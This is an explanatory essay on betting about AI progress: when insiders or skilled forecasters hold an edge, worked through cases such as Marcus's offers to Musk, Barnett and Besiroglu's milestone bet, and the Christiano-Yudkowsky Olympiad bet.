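On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The company warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. If Alice had bet in September that AI wouldn't prove a particular theorem that year, an OpenAI employee on the other side might already have read the proof.

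Outsiders knew OpenAI had a strong unreleased model, because the company had announced a result from it the month before. Alice can allow for that by assuming the best private model is somewhat better than the best public one. But she still wouldn't know which theorems the model had proved, and bets are usually about something that specific.

An insider knows mainly about one company, so his knowledge is more useful for betting that some company will succeed than that none will. Suppose four developers each have an independent 30% chance of passing some test by the end of the year. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. An employee who has seen his company's model pass knows that a bet that at least one will pass is a winner, provided the company publishes the result in time. An employee who knows that his company will fail has learned much less, because the chance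 that at least one of the other three passes is still 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

Alice should therefore be more wary of an insider who bets that *some* AI will do a given task soon than of one who bets that none will. At even odds, she should accept the second insider's bet even if she is certain that he has seen his own company fail at it. This changes if the bet is only about his company, because then he may be certain of the outcome whichever side he takes.

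An insider may also have seen a benchmark score early, but that helps him less if he doesn't know which version of the test will count for the bet. Astra, for example, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Questions about the next few decades

An early look at the next model helps a bettor less when the deadline is further away. If an employee sees each model six months before the public does, that could decide a bet about next summer. For a bet about 2045 it is a small advantage, and Alice can allow for it by imagining that today's public models are six months more advanced. But if an insider has seen something that changes the whole trend, such as a model that can do most of the work of building its successor, a six-month correction would be far too small.

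Some insiders do expect such a change soon. According to The Decoder, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and highly ranked forecasters, got much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

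These forecasts are about different events. The institute defined AGI as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could design its successor well before AI meets that standard. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a $1 ticket on AGI by 2050 would be worth roughly 40 cents to that person, not 50.

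Insiders may expect fast progress because they have seen unreleased models. But people who already expected fast progress are also more likely to join an AI developer, and once there they may own shares that gain value if others agree with them. Beliefs they held before taking the job aren't inside information. Nobody can yet separate the two explanations by checking who was right, because the relevant forecasts haven't come due.

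The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If Alice had been relying on the experts, that is a reason for her to make her dates earlier. It doesn't show that insiders have an edge over her, since an outsider who extrapolated from the published scores might have beaten the experts too. High scores may also take years to turn into AI that does people's jobs.

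So Ben's job alone is a weak reason for Alice to refuse a bet about 2045. She might ask for slightly better odds, but she would need a much stronger reason to refuse generous ones.

### What professional forecasters are better at

A professional forecaster's main advantage is calibration, which means that of the things he calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. Suppose Alice is right only 75% of the time when she says 90%. A forecaster who has noticed this can charge her 85 cents for tickets worth 75 cents on average. He can make money without knowing anything about the developer.

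In *Betting and consent*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that people who forecast much worse than he does can't give fully informed consent to the bets he offers them. If they knew how much better he was, they wouldn't bet, and they tend to find out only by losing. When he offers such a bet, he writes, he is telling the other person, among other things, "I think what you just said is bullshit, or at least uncalibrated". He expects to leave them with less money and a better sense of their own fallibility.

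He still feels fine about most of these bets. He won a bit over €500 from a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory who thought Donald Trump would return to office after losing the 2020 election. He has no qualms about betting with fellow forecasters or people whose judgement he respects. He plans to try sending others the essay before they bet.

Few people who offer bets admit as openly as Sempere does that they choose opponents they expect to beat. If he offers Alice a bet, she should ask whether she has been too sure of something. But his clearest examples involve people who were wildly overconfident, including one who said he would bet all his money and then backed down. Beating them is weak evidence of how he would do against a careful person on a question about AI.

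Alice can also reduce this kind of disadvantage, though she can't find out what an employee knows. She can write down her forecasts, score them and check how often her 80% predictions come true. If about 80% of them do, a forecaster can't profit just by betting that she is overconfident. He can still look for a question she has misjudged, and he probably reads resolution terms better than she does, since he has seen many questions end in disputes.

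Skilled forecasters haven't given a very different answer about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and their median date was 2047, only three years before the experts' date. It will be a long time before anyone can score either forecast.

### When the other side uses an AI

Ben doesn't have to be a good forecaster himself if he can ask an AI. In 2026 an AI won one of the Metaculus Cups, seasonal forecasting tournaments on the website Metaculus.

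AI models have done less well when betting against a market. *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models traded on Kalshi for 34 days in January and February 2026, starting with $10,000 each. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 4.4% to 26.8% and averaging 13.8%. A month is a short trial, and developers have released stronger models since.

Even those six models might have done well against Alice, because she is one person, while a market price combines the views of many traders, some of them very good. But before she answers Ben, she can also ask an AI for a forecast and for ways the wording of the bet could put her at a disadvantage. If it gives 55% where she said 80%, she has a reason to recheck her forecast, whatever Ben knows. If its forecast is close to hers, the possibility that Ben asked a similar model is a poor reason to refuse.

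The table gives a rough judgement of how large each advantage is. A "large" advantage is enough to justify refusing a bet that looks very good, while slightly better odds would make up for a "small" one.

| Type of question | Likely size of the other side's edge | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company's release date or product plans | Large for insiders, especially in the last few days | Moderate: one dismissal and many suspected trades |
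| What AI will be able to do within months | Large if an insider has seen a model succeed, often small if he has only seen his own company's model fail | Moderate that unreleased models are ahead, weak on how often insiders bet on it |
| AI and society decades from now | Small for insiders and forecasters alike | Weak: almost no forecasts have come due |
| Any AI question, when a professional forecaster makes the offer | Moderate against people who don't score their own forecasts, smaller against those who do | Weak for AI, stronger for people who are plainly overconfident |

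## Were refusals of AI bets cautious or evasive?

Since 2021, critics and researchers have publicly offered bets on AI to people they disagreed with. Some of those people accepted, some explained why they wouldn't, and some never answered. To tell caution from evasion, it helps to know who probably knew more, who wrote the terms, whether the person offered the bet could have proposed different ones, and what reason they gave for refusing. Not answering is different from a stated refusal because it gives no reason.

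### Marcus's offers to Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticizing current AI, responded by drafting a $100,000 bet. According to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the website of the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded. Musk didn't reply.

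Marcus had written the terms with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. To count as AGI, an AI would have to manage at least three of these five tasks:

- Watch films and say accurately what is going on in them.
- Read novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from plain-language instructions.
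- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Fear of Marcus's private information would be a weak excuse for Musk. Musk ran Tesla, which was developing self-driving software, while Marcus was criticizing the industry from outside. Marcus might have had better judgement, but he was a committed sceptic who would probably have made the offer whatever he had recently learned. Suppose "most likely" meant 60% and the bet was at even odds. Musk should then have refused only if Marcus was more than 1.5 times as likely to offer the bet if AGI would be late as if it would arrive on time.

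The terms aren't a much better excuse. Marcus chose all five tasks, but Musk needed only three, and anything that deserved to be called AGI should manage all five. The terms may even have been too generous to Musk. In January 2025, the forecast on a question linked from Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If those were the five tasks from 2022, Musk passed up a bet he would probably have won.

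Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his pronouncements were little more than hunches. They conceded that the money was "chump change" to him. To someone worth $200 billion, $500,000 is like 25 cents to someone worth $100,000. Musk had almost nothing to gain, and a reply would have drawn attention to a critic. Famous people ignore most public challenges, whether or not they believe what they have said. If sincere people in his position ignored 95% of such offers and insincere people ignored 99%, a reader who had thought him 80% likely to be sincere would lower that estimate only to 79% after his silence.

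Musk made a stronger claim in 2024, when he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't, and Damion Hankejh, who took Marcus's side, raised the offer to $10 million. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's representatives about it and got no answer.

This time Marcus wrote that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place either. He understood Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can. Marcus and Hankejh could therefore win by finding one exception, and Marcus thought there were probably hundreds or more. Even an AI with a 99% chance of managing each of 100 tasks would manage all of them only 37% of the time, if the chances were independent.

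Marcus's terms were demanding because Musk's claim was strong. If Musk expected to lose a bet on his own forecast, he should have lowered the forecast as well as declining the bet. He would have a better excuse if Marcus had misread him. "Smarter than any one human" could mean better overall, with some weak spots, but Musk could easily have proposed a bet on that version in a post on X. He had also said "my guess" and "probably", so he may have been only slightly more than 50% confident, with little reason to want even odds.

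Musk would have lost on Marcus's reading of the claim. He therefore ignored one bet he would probably have won and another he would have lost, which suggests his silence had little to do with whether the bets were good.

### A generous offer to Samo Burja

Silence is even harder to interpret when the person may not have seen the offer. The analyst Samo Burja said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in the next 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger, who had left a machine learning job three years earlier to work on AI safety, offered him $1,000 against $100 that it would arrive within five.

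At those odds, Burja needed only a 9% chance of being right to break even. If he put his chance at 90%, the bet was worth $890 to him on average. At that confidence, it would be a bad bet only if Helm-Burger was more than 90 times as likely to offer it if AGI was less than five years away as if it was not.

Helm-Burger also explained his reasons, in case they persuaded Burja not to bet. He expected language models to help human scientists test many more ideas, even if the models fell short of AGI. He also thought neuroscience contained findings that AI researchers hadn't yet tried at scale. Burja could then judge most of the evidence for himself.

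The settlement terms were less clear than the odds. Helm-Burger proposed to settle the bet by a Metaculus question on the date of AGI, and one reader complained that he hadn't laid out the criteria. Burja doesn't appear in the discussion below the post. He may have disliked the terms, had no interest in $1,000, or never heard of the offer.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In 2022 a post addressed to leaders of the effective altruism movement claimed there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They named seven milestones and bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. Takers who preferred a 2030 deadline would risk $3 to win $1. A taker therefore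 had to put the chance of at least two milestones at 50% or more for the 2026 deadline, or 75% or more for 2030.

Two people accepted. A user called Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. Helm-Burger, who later made his offer to Burja, risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version.

Others explained why they wouldn't bet. One reader pointed out that giving dangerous AI a 30% chance isn't the same as claiming that two of these milestones are 50% or 75% likely. Matthew Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took the post seriously ought to think them much more likely than 30%. Both had a point, but the reader could refuse the bet without contradicting the post.

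Several readers objected that money would be worth little to them after the event the bet was about. Another calculated that a winner of the 2030 bet would earn 33% in about eight years, or less than 4% a year, which is less than they could expect from an index fund. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had tried to address this by offering a series of two-year contracts. One would-be taker wanted to void the bet if the major AI developers deliberately slowed down. None of these objections depended on what the offerers might know.

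The people offering the bets knew less than readers might have assumed. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH benchmark as full of hard competition problems. After a breakthrough on the benchmark, he downloaded the dataset, read the problems and found that many were routine. He later went through all seven milestones and said he was shocked by his own reasoning.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
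|---|---|
| More than 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or with hardware worth $1 billion | They would easily lose if computing kept doubling every six months for 3.5 years |
| More than 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were simple |
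| More than 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought they were right |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | He wasn't sure what he had been thinking |

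They had also made it easy for takers by requiring only two of the seven. If each milestone had an independent 25% chance, at least two would happen 56% of the time, enough to make the even-odds bet worth taking. (The milestones weren't really independent, since fast progress would help with most of them.)

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, although the earlier deadline was still more than two years away. A reader who declined because the offerers studied AI forecasts and chose the terms, and so must know something, would have missed a winning bet. One result can't show that deferring to forecasters is usually a mistake. But the benchmarks were public, so a reader could have looked at the problems instead of guessing how closely the offerers had looked.

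One commenter wondered whether forum members with short timelines believed what they said, since dozens or hundreds of them had seen the offer and so few had accepted. Barnett, who had offered the bet and had reason to regret it, defended those who declined. He didn't think many people had realized how weak some of the benchmarks were, since that was hard to see without studying the details. His explanation accounts for the refusals at least as well as insincerity does, and so do the readers' objections about money.

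Some people also misread the offerers, taking the odds to mean that Barnett and Besiroglu privately expected AGI soon. Barnett answered that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He also said he would probably lose the 2030 bet. It was still worth offering because he was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

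### Christiano's offer to bet on "whatever you want"

Refusing a bet should be harder to excuse when the person refusing could have chosen the question. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, offered to bet Eliezer Yudkowsky about "whatever you want". In chat logs with Cotra, the two argue about how AI will develop. Christiano expected fairly steady progress, with large jumps becoming rarer as more people and money entered the field. Yudkowsky thought AGI could arrive abruptly and didn't think trends in other technologies were much help in predicting it.

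Christiano said frustration was a large part of why he offered to bet. Yudkowsky kept saying that people like Christiano get surprised by reality, which Christiano thought was nonsense. The offer was therefore a challenge to that general claim, not a sign that Christiano had learned something about a particular question.

When Ajeya Cotra, another researcher in the discussion, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't accepted, he said he had assumed that a bet needed an actual disagreement, so he couldn't just find something superforecasters were sure of and demand that Christiano bet against it. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He also expected that they would both look up the same data and base their forecasts on it, leaving nothing to bet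 on.

He also thought benchmarks favored Christiano's view for the wrong reason. Developers work to raise benchmark scores, so the scores can improve steadily even when the abilities they are supposed to measure don't. People's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also harder to use to settle a bet.

These reasons concern the terms of the bets, and they are plausible. Two people can disagree strongly about the last few years before AGI and still make similar predictions for next year. But the reasons also limit what Yudkowsky could claim. Christiano told him that anyone who calls a way of reasoning "garbage empirically" ought to be willing to bet about something. If they agreed about everything they could observe, he said, that was fine, but then the evidence hadn't ruled out Christiano's view. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to revise his claim to say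 that Christiano's style of reasoning explained the past badly when Yudkowsky tried to use it. This is close to following the rule "bet or update", except that Yudkowsky changed his description of the disagreement rather than a probability.

Yudkowsky's reply to another proposal came closer to a concern about adverse selection. Christiano was willing to bet against superforecasters on machine learning. As Cotra described it, Yudkowsky would find one of their forecasts, and Christiano would work out which side he wanted. Yudkowsky was interested in seeing where Christiano disagreed with them, but he wouldn't promise in advance to take the superforecasters' side. He said they had been wrong about AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and he didn't think Christiano had "zero actual domain expertise".

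Yudkowsky was right to be careful. Under that arrangement, somebody else sets the odds and the person with more expertise picks the side, like the friend with the covered coin. Suppose superforecasters put an event at 50% and Christiano correctly puts it at 60%. He pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and makes 10 cents on average. If the correct figure is 40% and he knows it, he sells the ticket for 50 cents and again makes 10 cents on average. Yudkowsky could choose a question on which he trusted the superforecasters, but he would still be betting only after seeing that Christiano wanted the other side.

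Yudkowsky had another reason for caution when he and Christiano discussed whether an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world economy was growing by 7% a year. Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky thought it more likely, but didn't want to bet at 80% until someone else had estimated when growth might reach 7% *without* much help from AI, a subject he said he hadn't specialized in. This gap in his knowledge worried him even though nobody had suggested that Christiano knew the answer.

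The problem with long-term bets was that Yudkowsky might never collect. Christiano later proposed one on whether the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about whether a clever new idea in a crowded field would help more than spending four times as much on computing. Christiano said he would be surprised if one did, while Yudkowsky expected that to keep happening. Christiano agreed that it would count significantly against his view if the AI company DeepMind beat its sister lab Google Brain at translation the next year by as much as ten times the computing power would have helped.

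### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one formal bet, on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians get two days to solve six problems. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%.

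Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits. An audience that starts by trusting both equally would multiply its trust in each by the probability he gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI wins gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If one does, the audience ends up trusting Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a gain of one bit. If none does, the ratio is 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor, so he gains about 10%, or an eighth of a bit. Each expected to gain slightly, according to his own probability.

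This works like the scoring rules that de Finetti preferred to bookies, because each man does best by stating what he believes. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a higher probability in advance if he wanted more credit for a gold medal, since he would then also lose more if there wasn't one. After they emailed, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

Readers questioned how much the result should count. One thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that doubling it was unreasonable as advice to other people and moved the passage to a footnote.

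Christiano also had reason to think that better-informed people might disagree with him. He believed that most people working in deep learning, even without inside evidence about current projects, would side with Yudkowsky and go higher than 16%, and he wrote that this made him uneasy about the bet. A former Olympiad medallist then told him that existing programs could probably solve most of the geometry problems, and that a favorable set of problems might let a narrow system win gold. Christiano found this quite plausible but kept his forecast at 8%, having already said he didn't plan to revise it.

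In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

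One reader of Christiano's post doubted that the announcement met the exact terms yet, while another thought it did. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one person had promised to concede or claim victory based on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. By that standard, Yudkowsky appears to have won.

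He had some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions at less than 4%, and in 2025 neither model solved it.

The same medal was one of Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, and they borrowed Christiano's criteria for it. In both bets, people who had thought about AI forecasting for years were too sceptical about AI's progress in mathematics. Anyone who refused to bet against them because they seemed to be experts would have missed a bet they would have won.

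### Brundage's bet at 10 to 1 against himself

On December 30, 2024, Miles Brundage accepted a bet built from Marcus's lists. Brundage had left OpenAI in October after six years there, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks he and Marcus agreed on. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

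Four of the ten tasks are things an ordinary adult might do: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two need expert skill, which are writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. An AI that does eight of the ten must do at least two of the last four, so it must do at least one task at a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel level.

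At odds of 10 to 1, Brundage needs to be 91% confident for the bet to make sense, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflected Brundage's confidence. Both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. This doesn't change the odds, but it gives both men much less to lose, and Brundage may have accepted odds that he would have refused with his savings at risk.

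Marcus had more reason than Musk to worry about what the other side knew, because Brundage had worked at OpenAI until two months earlier and could have seen unreleased models. But the odds were good enough to outweigh that risk. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Someone who started from that figure should have refused Marcus's side only if Brundage was at least about 49 times as likely to offer these odds when he was going to win as when he was going to lose. A reader commenting on the bet told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

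They dealt openly with several problems in the terms. They left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, or close to it. An AI will have to convert 20 out of 20 such papers. They also set a rough budget of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so that AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody has tried it.

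A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will need that freedom, since they can't look up whether a screenplay is of Oscar caliber in any data source. Even the video game task could be disputed, because an AI's success at unfamiliar games can depend heavily on the software around it, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

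The bet is still open. The 17% chance forecasters gave Brundage is now a poor guide, because it dates from the first month of a three-year bet and AI has improved a great deal since. Whoever wins, Brundage accepted a critic's tasks and gave the critic long odds, which is hard to explain if he didn't mean what he had been saying.

### Refusals that cite the other side's knowledge

It is hard to find clear public examples of AI researchers turning down a bet because an insider or skilled forecaster knew more. Yudkowsky's remark about Christiano's expertise comes closest, but Yudkowsky was declining to commit in advance to one type of bet, and he soon agreed to another.

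In these cases, most of the people who considered that others might know better bet anyway. Christiano was uneasy that deep-learning researchers would take the other side, and he lost. The only person who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's even-odds bet wrote that he should probably take into account that nobody else had. He still "foolishly" thought he would win, and he did.

Examples may be scarce for several reasons. People who refuse because the other side may know more may do so privately, since saying so means admitting that they would expect to lose. Insiders may offer few bets, because employees who bet on confidential information can lose their jobs. Many of the best-known offers come from outsiders challenging people with more access, who can't plausibly say they refused because the outsider may know more. The laboratory experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that most people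 don't think about what an offer implies about the other side's knowledge.

Given this shortage, anyone who explains a particular silence by adverse selection is supplying a reason that the silent person never gave. Refusing a bet on those grounds could still be reasonable.

| Offer | Who probably knew more | Who wrote the terms | Could the taker make a counter-offer? | Reason given | Cautious or evasive? |
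|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and others to Musk, 2022 | Musk | Marcus and Davis | Yes | None | Unclear, but the other side's knowledge is a weak excuse |
| Marcus and Hankejh to Musk, 2024 | Musk | Marcus, based on Musk's claim | Yes | None | Unclear, but if he expected to lose he should have changed his claim |
| Helm-Burger to Burja | Unclear, and Helm-Burger explained his evidence | Helm-Burger | Yes | None | Unclear, since Burja may not have seen it |
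| Barnett and Besiroglu to people with short timelines, 2022 | Neither side, since the benchmarks were public | Barnett and Besiroglu | Yes, and readers suggested changes | The odds, the wait and the low value of money after AGI | Mostly cautious, though the bet was a good one |
| Christiano to Yudkowsky, 2021 | Christiano, about machine learning | Left open for Yudkowsky to suggest | Yes | No clear disagreement, unclear terms and, in one case, Christiano's expertise | Mostly cautious, and he later bet on the Olympiad |
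| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Brundage | Both, from Marcus's lists | Yes, and they changed the tasks | None needed | Neither, since both accepted |
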